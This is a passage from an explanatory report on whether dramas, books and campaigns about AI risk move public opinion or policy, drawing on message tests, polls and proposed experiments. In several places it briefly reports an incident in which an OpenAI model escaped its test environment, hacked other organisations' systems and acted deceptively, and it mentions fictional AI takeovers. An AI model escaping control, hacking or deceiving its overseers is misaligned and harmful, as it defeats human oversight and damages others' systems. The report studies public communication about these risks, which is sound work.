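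Another problem with the question about action is that people have to predict their own behaviour. Viewers of *The Age of Stupid* made promises about flying that they didn't keep. Trippenbach and colleagues also found reason for caution in their own focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and likewise found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, even though AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue there.

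Average scores can also hide a minority who strongly favor a message. A message that 30% of people call the best and 35% call the worst gets about the same score as one that hardly anybody feels strongly about. A group that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might reasonably prefer the divisive message.

### Willingness to act

A British trial offers better evidence about what moves people to act because it randomly assigned people to different arguments and included a real petition. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the trial, testing 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people, and described the results in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The environmental argument did best, jobs ranked well below it, and extinction again came last.

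*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores show the order of the arguments more clearly than the size of their effects, because on an index scaled to the top result, the best argument could score 100 even if it raised willingness only slightly. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation, but that total covers all the arguments, so it can't show which ones persuaded people to sign.

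The trial tested 11 arguments, with only about 300 people for each, so the margin of error on the difference between any two would be roughly 0.16 standard deviations. That is larger than the usual advantage of stories over other messages. The trial was probably large enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but the order in the middle is less certain.

Anger was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act, more so than fear or anxiety. The researchers did not assign people to be angry, though, and people who get angry about AI may be the kind who sign petitions anyway.

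Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. That fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so the winning theme fits the fund's priorities. The result could still be right, and the researchers preregistered the trial, which limited how far they could adjust the analysis afterwards. But a second team should repeat the trial, preferably in the United States.

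According to the essay, real-world events match the trial's results. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a march takes most of a day.

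### A real escape

The most encouraging result for people who want to talk about catastrophe comes from focus groups in which participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

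The script began with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation. In the first round, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that it had a "sizable persuasive effect" on both sides, and that people who had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible.

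The account of the incident is much more like a story than the warnings were, because something happens in it. It also gave participants a real case to remember, which stories about AI takeover usually lack. Participants began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films without being asked, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

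That admission is also a reason to be careful about the result. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, for instance replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the warmer reaction, and so could differences between the groups or two more weeks of AI news.

Focus groups can show why a message fails, as these did when conservatives distrusted the executives' warnings, but they are poor at measuring how many people a message persuades. A dozen or so people are too few to represent a country, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. Engagious did not randomly assign anyone to hear a different script. It does not say in its summary who commissioned the tests, how many people took part or how far the dials moved. Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI and found it weak,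 but a script written by an AI company to persuade people might have done better.

### One victim

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues tested very short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the harm. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited the versions to match in length and tone. They gave one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

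Concern rose after every story. It rose 0.06 points more after stories with an individual victim, which is a small difference on any ordinary rating scale. The plausible range for that difference is from almost zero to about 0.12 points. Earlier research on identifiable victims also found a real but usually weak effect.

Ward's team attribute the difference to vividness. When they adjusted for how vivid people found the stories, the remaining effect of having an individual victim was about 0.02 and could have been due to chance. This doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern, since people who were more worried by a story might also have rated it as more vivid. According to one chart's caption, the stories about individuals seemed less vivid, but this contradicts both the text and the analysis and is probably a mistake.

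The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports. A writer therefore doesn't need a real victim to make a danger from AI feel serious, which is encouraging for dramas like *Handover*. But people already understand how a nerve agent kills, and a human presumably decides to use it. The study did not include a story in which AI takes over, so it doesn't show whether focusing on one victim would work as well for extinction. The nerve agent story may also have been the most compelling simply because dying is worse than being the subject of a deepfake.

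### Do these results conflict?

They conflict less than they seem to, because each test asked a different question.

| Test | What people read or heard | What it measured | How catastrophe did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-and-worst choices, US | Short messages on six themes | Which message people thought would make them act | Extinction came last |
| Randomised trial, UK | Arguments about 11 harms | Willingness to act | Extinction came last |
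| Dial tests, US | A script about present and future harms | Reactions while listening, and discussion | Plausible to conservatives only after a real example |
| Paired stories, US, UK and Australia | Short stories about individuals or statistics | Change in concern | A hypothetical nerve-agent story did best; no takeover story |

The nerve-agent story belongs under weapons of mass destruction, a theme that did moderately well in the American survey, rather than under extinction. The dial tests did not compare themes, but they suggest that talking about jobs and children can get an audience to listen, and that a real incident can then make a larger danger believable. These findings are consistent with extinction still being the worst theme to open with.

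Surveys that ask people what worries them, without trying to persuade them, are harder to reconcile. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), which surveyed 2,004 British adults and 102 members of Parliament, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried both groups more than jobs did. In August 2026, Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who supported a pause in AI development what they most wanted companies or governments to fix during it. About 20% chose safety, loss of control or harm from AI, and 10% chose job losses. But "safety" is a much broader category than extinction, so someone who picks it may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

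How distant a subject feels may matter less than people who favor stories about present harms assume. The personal stories in *The As-If Machine* changed attitudes far more on satellites than on science funding, yet they made both subjects feel closer by nearly the same amount (0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations compared with the expert's account). If AI takeover resembles science funding in this respect, a film could make it feel close without winning much support for a law.

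None of these tests compared a story about takeover with an equally good story about jobs, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The themes appeared as short messages and arguments, which may put extinction at a disadvantage because an AI takeover is harder to picture from one sentence than a job loss. A producer could film two versions of the first episode of *Handover*, one in which the AI system replaces Lena and her colleagues and one in which it escapes their control. Half the audience, chosen at random, would see each version, and two further groups would get a plain explainer, one on each subject. Comparing the four groups would show whether storytelling makes a bigger difference for extinction than for jobs.

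### Support for the wrong policies

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, has a different objection to leading with present harms. According to Transformer, he thinks a popular movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction. He also thinks the demands that rally a crowd, such as child-safety laws or a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He doesn't want a mass campaign about extinction either. He believes the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

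There are already examples of what worries him. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, opponents of a huge Meta data centre objected to the secrecy around the project and its use of scarce electricity. They forced the company to abandon it in 2022, and the government later restricted the largest data centres to two sites. The rule they helped to win doesn't require anybody to test an AI model. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar says in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* that voters' main concern about AI is whether it will devastate their economic future. He proposes a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaces many jobs. This responds sensibly to what voters told him, but it would do little to stop a system like the one in *Handover*.

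Trippenbach and colleagues reply that anger about narrow harms can produce broad rules. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators could require companies to test chatbots before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. The same rules could later apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that a campaign might stall at age limits or symbolic bans instead. The technology founder's essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about harm to children and has since been extended by the government to AI chatbots. But the essay says its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for the most advanced AI.

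Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, gives the more practical reply that Congress will pass some AI legislation whatever happens, and that the groups that turn up in large numbers will decide what it contains. If people worried about extinction stay away, he argues, nobody else will ask for the rules they want.

The dial tests offer some support for combining the two approaches. In the first round, participants backed all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests for dangerous AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted these specific measures. A campaign could therefore open with concerns about jobs or children and still ask for safety tests.

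But people can agree to all six policies on a list without choosing between them, and a legislator may have time for only one. Researchers could test Leicht's objection by showing people a story about either lost jobs or an AI takeover, then asking them to choose a single law for Congress to pass this year. If most people who saw the story about jobs chose retraining or unemployment pay, and most who saw the one about takeover chose safety tests, he would have a strong case.

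## Have campaigns about AI risk moved national opinion or policy?

Americans became more worried about AI during 2025 and 2026, while advocates released a scenario, a bestselling book, a documentary and many videos. Nobody has shown that these campaigns caused the rise in worry. Most probably reached too few people to change national poll results noticeably. Some have reached powerful politicians directly, but there is little sign that those politicians changed their policies as a result.

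### The campaigns and their audiences

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit funded by donations, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems that automate AI research could become superhuman by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, its makers slow down in time. The team, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presented it as a forecast, but other groups promoted it as a story. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, turned it into a video that got several million views.

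Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* got media attention but did not move the public to act. They point out that no mass movement appeared and that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the prominent warnings of 2023, but they did not survey readers of *AI 2027*. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. However, search data are a crude measure because Google scales its published figures to the busiest period, so a later surge can make earlier interest look like almost nothing.

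*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a donor-funded nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and destroys humanity. The Harvard survey tested a talk about the book, and nobody seems to have tested the book itself.

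*The AI Doc* had a commercial distributor, Focus Features, and Academy Award-winning producers. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI experts what kind of world his child will inherit, so the film has a main character as well as arguments. According to the box-office site The Numbers, it opened in 786 American cinemas, and its takings fell 61% in its second weekend. It closed after two weeks, having earned $1.27 million. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw it, or one American adult in 2,500. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend.

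Muldowney and Bender dismiss the film as hype in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026). It had a second chance to find an audience when it reached Netflix. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology told supporters that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film, a figure that measures access rather than viewing. The Center, whose three co-founders appear in the film, asked supporters to share it with five people and host screenings, hoping to create "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives".

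The follow-up campaign covers more than extinction risk. The Center for Humane Technology asks people to support seven principles. Two are safety testing and international limits on AI, and others concern company liability, chatbot design, jobs and privacy. If a legislature passed a privacy law, the campaign could fairly call it a success, but the law would not show that the public had come to take an AI takeover seriously.

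ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also fund YouTube creators. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared AI safety channels by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusted for their own judgement of each channel's audience and message. This is better than counting views, but it doesn't measure whether the videos persuaded anyone.

AI companies and their investors tell a more hopeful story and have more money to spend on it. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign that year, 40 times the Future of Life Institute's grant for its *AI Narrative Project*. Some of the industry's messages are stories, such as Meta's television advertisements in which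 residents of Altoona, Iowa, describe what its data centre has done for their town. Google commissioned short films about people and AI through its AI on Screen programme, hoping for stories that were less nightmarish than Hollywood's usual ones.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these hopeful stories work either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This doesn't prove that the industry's campaigns failed, because trust might have been lower without them.

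### How large a change could a poll detect?

If a film about AI takeover were a hit, 5% of American adults, or about 13 million people, might watch it. Films and broadcasts raise agreement with a statement by an average of nine percentage points in an audience that starts out evenly split. If this film had that effect on its viewers, national agreement would rise by 5% of nine points, or 0.45 points.

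To detect that change, pollsters would need to question a very large number of people before the film and the same number after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here n is the number of people in each poll, p is the share who agree (0.5) and Δ is the change (0.0045). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Each poll would need about 194,000 people, and detecting a change half as large would take four times as many.

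| Share of adults who watch | Rise among viewers | National rise | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (*The AI Doc* in cinemas) | 9 points | 0.004 points | About 3 billion |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 0.225 points | 775,000 |
| 5% | 9 points | 0.45 points | 194,000 |
| 40% (roughly the share who saw *The Day After*) | 9 points | 3.6 points | 3,000 |

Polls on AI are far smaller than most of these figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, asked 1,330 Americans the same questions about AI in February and March as it asked 1,320 in June and July. Two polls of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least 5.4 points. A film that moved its viewers by nine points would have to reach 60% of all adults to cause a change that large. Pollsters need even bigger samples than the formula gives, because weighting the results to match the population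 adds random error.

A change of 0.45 points could still matter. It represents about 1.2 million people, and if 1% of them contacted Congress, legislators would receive nearly 12,000 messages. But a change that small will not show up in national polls, and there is reason to doubt that a film caused a six-point jump after its release.

### What the polls show

To show a trend, pollsters must repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare. The most useful series began when YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about AI causing the end of the human race (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...*, 2023). YouGov repeated the question in November 2023. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

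| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in that period and newspapers covered it widely. The statement may have slowed the fall, but it did not start a lasting rise.

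Apart from the timing, little suggests that *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, caused concern to rise from 37% in a poll before its release to 43% in a poll after. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point rise is only just too large to dismiss as chance. If reading the scenario raised concern by nine points, two-thirds of American adults would have had to read it to account for the rise. Pessimism was also growing before it came out. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, and then to 47% in June.

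Answers to that question showed no clear change after the book and *The AI Doc* came out. When YouGov (2026) asked it again between 31 March and 2 April, 46% expected a negative effect, almost the same as nine months earlier. By then the book had been on sale for more than six months, but the film had been in cinemas for less than a week, so the poll is weak evidence about the film's effect.

The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) indicates that worry was growing again by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A single film could hardly explain the 19-point rise among liberals, because an average effect of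 nine points would account for less than half of it even if every liberal in the country had watched the film.

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was steadier. It was 53% in a Quinnipiac University poll, little changed since March. People may have become more afraid of an AI catastrophe without becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives.

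Comparing polls that ask different questions can easily create a false trend. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In June, a poll for *The Argument* magazine found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a much higher figure, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival". On one chart, the last four figures would show fear almost tripling over the summer, but much of that increase could come from the wording, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

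Even the YouGov question is ambiguous. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "how concerned are you" could mean how worried people are given the odds, or how bad they think the outcome would be. A film that made extinction more vivid might make people think it would be worse without changing how likely they think it is.

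### Believing in the danger without caring about the issue

The poll for *The Argument* is the most discouraging evidence for campaigners. It covered 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). While 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

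These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That means roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but the difference is small. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone hardly affects how voters rank the issue, a film that persuades more people of this may not make AI a bigger issue at elections.

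Many of these voters may not fully mean what they tell pollsters. Others may think nothing can be done, or that the danger is decades away. A campaign would need a different story for each group, and the poll cannot show how many people belong to each. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think voters will see the danger as theoretical until they notice its effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to change this.

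### Too many causes at once

The September 2026 polls show why nobody can credit a trend to one campaign. *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix in the middle of the month, the same week that industry figures were warning publicly about AI. Americans had also recently heard about rogue AI agents, including the OpenAI model that hacked other organisations' systems. Democracy Now! said in its introduction to an interview with Roher that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study the subject.

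Fear about jobs was growing too. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT had also doubled since 2023, to 34%, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in 2025. People who have watched a chatbot do an hour of their work in seconds may conclude that AI is powerful without seeing a documentary about it.

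*The AI Doc* was also not the only story available. Weitzman (2026) reviewed another "anxiety-provoking" documentary, *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, at a New York festival in June. In October Netflix had *AI Gone Wild*, about the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that it distorted what had happened, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026). By November, *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) was treating films with villains from the technology industry as a trend. Older films also still have influence. Yam said that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Almost everyone has seen a story about dangerous AI, so a poll can't compare people who have with people who haven't.

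These causes also affect each other. When AI is in the news, a streaming service is more likely to promote a film about it, and journalists are more likely to interview the director. A film may also change how people react to later events. Suppose Ruth's brother Tom watches *The AI Doc* in April and isn't worried. In August he reads that a model has escaped its test environment, remembers the film, and starts to worry. If he would have ignored the news without having seen the film, then both were necessary for his worry, and it makes no sense to ask what share of it the film caused.

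The best argument that campaigns matter more than the arithmetic suggests is that years of stories may have prepared people to see a real incident as a warning rather than a technical fault. But this argument needs to be tested, because it could make any campaign look successful: supporters could always say the campaign had prepared people for whatever happened next.

### Reaching leaders directly

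A campaign can affect policy by persuading a few policymakers, even if national opinion doesn't change. The best-known example of a story reaching a policymaker is President Biden watching the *Mission: Impossible* film, although the film was not part of a campaign. Work on the policy behind his October 2023 executive order had started before the film reached cinemas that July. Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, and his staff were already negotiating the safety commitments that seven companies announced in July. Reagan's arms proposals likewise came before he saw *The Day After*.

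The film might still have made Biden more determined. Suppose the order had a 90% chance of happening without the film, and the film raised it to 92%. That would be a large effect for one evening's viewing, but no researcher could detect it. The order lasted only until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A law would have been much harder to undo.

A leader can take a story seriously and still draw a different lesson from it than its writers hoped. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, he replied that China might not pause and could end up ahead. Two months later, the administration published an AI Action Plan that Trippenbach and colleagues describe as favouring acceleration over reducing risks.

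Coincidence is also easy to mistake for influence. California's governor signed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models less than two weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, but the legislature had passed it three days before the book came out. The bill's sponsor had been working on such rules since before the governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024.

Stories of real victims have a clearer link to legislation. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for a California law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. She could tell legislators from her family's experience about the specific harm the law addressed, which no one can do for an AI takeover.

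ControlAI has had some success with briefing politicians directly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, many of them after its staff had briefed them. However, signing a statement is easy for a politician, and the British government had not introduced such rules. The support suggests that meetings may achieve more with legislators than films do, at least per person reached.

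In the United States, a lack of public support does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI safety laws. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so a film could raise that figure by at most 14 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigns therefore have more room to raise support for the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but would probably also meet more resistance. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, which most voters already supported. Campaigns need more voters to care enough about such measures to punish legislators who refuse to pass them.

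### How to test a real campaign

The experiment with a drama, an explainer and an unrelated programme would show which works better on people who agree to watch, but not what effect a film has when it is released to the public. Two other designs could show that effect.

In one, researchers invite people to watch the film instead of requiring them to. They survey a few thousand adults who have not seen it, then offer half of them, chosen at random, a free way to watch it at home. The other half get the same offer for a documentary on an unrelated subject, so that neither group can easily guess the purpose. After two months and again after six, the researchers ask everyone about AI, among many other topics, in a survey with no obvious connection to the film.

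Suppose 40% of the people invited to the film watch it, and 5% of those not invited find it on their own. Viewing then differs by 35 percentage points between the groups. If the film moves its viewers by nine points, the groups' average answers will differ by 35% of nine, or about 3.2 points. Dividing 3.2 by 0.35 gives the effect on people who watched because they were invited, who are the people a campaign's publicity could add to the audience. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would bring back the problem of worried people choosing to watch.

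Detecting a 3.2-point effect requires about 4,000 people in each group, or about 2,000 if the researchers use each person's earlier answers to reduce random variation. At $30 per person for all the surveys, 4,000 people would cost $120,000, roughly half of the grant for the *AI Narrative Project*. If the film moves its viewers by only 4.5 points, the study would need four times as many people.

An experiment based on invitations would miss the effect of publicity and conversation, which seems to have been important for *The Day After*. A staggered release could measure it. A campaign would choose half of the roughly 210 US television markets by lottery, then hold screenings and buy advertising there two months before the rest. Everyone in the early markets would count as treated, including people who only heard about the film at work. *The AI Doc* opened in Australia seven weeks after the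 United States, but comparing the two countries would not reliably show the film's effect, because nobody chose the order at random, the audiences were small, and the countries differ in too many other ways.

A staggered release would still produce only a small difference in overall opinion. If early publicity persuades an extra 10% of adults to watch, opinion in the two sets of markets will differ by only about 0.9 points, and detecting that would take about 48,000 interviews in each. Researchers could avoid most of this cost by counting actions instead. Petitions record signatories' postcodes, and a campaign's website can record where people were when they used it to write to Congress. Jacobsen used this approach to find the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* on carbon offsets, without interviewing anyone.

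Either design could also test whether stories prepare people for real events. AI incidents were common enough in 2026 that another might well happen between the first and last surveys. If both groups hear the same news and the people invited to the film react more strongly, the film changed how they understood the news. If they react no differently, campaigners should stop assuming that the film had this effect.

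## Can storytelling about AI risk backfire or divide people by party?

Storytelling about AI risk could do harm in at least five ways. It might cause a backlash, moving people towards the opposite view. People might avoid the subject or decide that nothing can help. Democrats and Republicans might come to disagree about it, advocates might lose credibility when a prediction fails, and investors might take the danger as a sign that AI is worth investing in. Party division is a more serious worry than outright backlash, which people mention most but which has little evidence behind it.

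| Possible failure | On other subjects | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| People move against the message | Rare | No sign of it in experiments so far |
| Avoidance or fatalism | Frightening messages usually work, but less well if they offer no solution | Plausible, barely tested |
| Party division | Shown for climate change, but films probably played a small part | A gap has opened, and nobody has shown that stories caused it |
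| Lost credibility after a failed prediction | Shown for tornado warnings | Untested |
| Belief in AI's power speeds investment | Not applicable | Plausible, with only anecdotes behind it |

### Do people move against the message?

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel somebody is threatening their freedom to choose will try to restore it, often by doing or believing the opposite of what they're urged to. He called this reactance. A viewer who senses that a drama about AI risk is trying to persuade him might come away more favorable to AI. Stories should carry less of this risk than lectures, since they provoked less resistance on average in Ratcliff and Sun's review.

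In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested many other political claims, and told Poynter (2016) that months of work with thousands of people had turned up no consistent evidence of the effect. Participants of all political views generally moved somewhat towards the facts, and were especially willing to when a correction contradicted the other side. Nyhan has since written that the backfire effect does not explain why false beliefs last.

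Alexander Coppock found much the same beyond factual corrections in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), which examined survey experiments on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. When Democrats and Republicans saw the same information, their views usually shifted in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A film that persuades viewers in both parties equally can still widen the gap between the parties if one party watches more. Suppose a film raises concern by nine points among viewers of either party, and 20% of Democrats but only 5% of Republicans see it. Concern rises by 1.8 points among all Democrats and by 0.45 among all Republicans, so the gap grows by about 1.4 points even though nobody became less concerned.

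*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes exceptions to the general pattern, from an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. Pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened parents' belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and a dramatic story about an infant in danger from measles strengthened belief in serious vaccine side effects. Perhaps the frightening material made medical dangers of every kind easier to imagine. A drama like *Handover* could similarly make viewers afraid of, say, the software that helps a hospital read scans.

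### Does fear need a way out?

Public health bodies disagree about whether to frighten people. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks it doesn't work. The doubts go back to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises them: people may stop paying attention, turn on the person delivering the message, or avoid the subject and play down the threat.

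*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* sets out the theory that researchers now use most, the extended parallel process model. A frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. If Ruth watches *Handover* and believes that a safety law would work and that she can help to pass it, she may write to her senator. If she sees no way to reduce the danger, she can calm herself by deciding that the film is silly. Many researchers therefore think a message about a threat needs to offer a feasible response.

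*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Compared with milder messages or none, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An effect of that size would raise agreement in an evenly divided audience from 50% to about 61%. Messages that included a statement about an effective or manageable response had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one still had an effect of 0.21. The review found no circumstances in which frightening people clearly backfired.

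Frightening messages have more effect when they tell people that the recommended action works. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), they had an effect of 0.35 with this reassurance and 0.18 without it. Telling people that they could manage the action made no clear difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without). Ruth already knows how to write to a senator, but she may doubt that a law could stop a system like the one in *Handover*. A scene in which a safety test catches a dangerous system might therefore do more good than a web address in the credits.

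These figures mostly compare different studies, so something other than the reassurance could explain part of the difference. Also, 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, where frightened people can often protect themselves. In the 11 comparisons about the environment, the average effect was only 0.06, enough to move an evenly divided audience from 50% to about 52%. AI risk is more like the environment, because nobody can avert an AI takeover alone.

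Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones, so a story about human extinction may be no more persuasive than one about a city-wide blackout. Messages that recommended a one-time action had about twice the effect of those that recommended a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21). That favours asking viewers to make one call before a vote over asking them to become activists.

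### Do people refuse to think about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets off psychological defences in most people, who then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people first push the thought away, then protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and existing worldview.

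The frightening message used the word "death" in 89 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. They used these samples to test three predictions from terror management theory, including that mentioning death should work better after a delay than immediately, and reported support for none of them.

Their test was strict, however, because they treated two averages as different only if the intervals around them did not overlap. On the day people saw the message, the average effect was 0.16 if it mentioned death (interval 0.04 to 0.27) and 0.34 if it did not (0.25 to 0.44). Those intervals barely overlap, and in a direct comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. More than two weeks later, the effects were 0.35 and 0.46, with no clear difference. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, but this is one comparison among many,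 and the messages that mentioned death still persuaded people.

The evidence for the theory itself is also contested. In a project called Many Labs 4, about 20 laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic experiments and found no effect. Some of the theory's supporters dispute how the laboratories carried out the work.

This research doesn't settle the question for AI. Its messages were about deaths from causes like smoking and car crashes, and participants had to look at what the researchers gave them. At home, people who don't want to think about extinction can watch something else. They don't always do so, though, and *The Day After* drew a huge audience after weeks of publicity about what it contained. In the tests on AI, people who read or heard about catastrophe usually raised their estimates of the danger. Extinction came last in two comparisons of messages, which fits the theory,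 but people may have ranked it last just because they found it hard to believe. A streaming service could test whether people avoid stories about extinction by describing the same film to half of its subscribers as a story about the end of humanity and to the other half as a thriller about a blackout, then counting how many in each group start watching.

### Did *An Inconvenient Truth* divide Americans?

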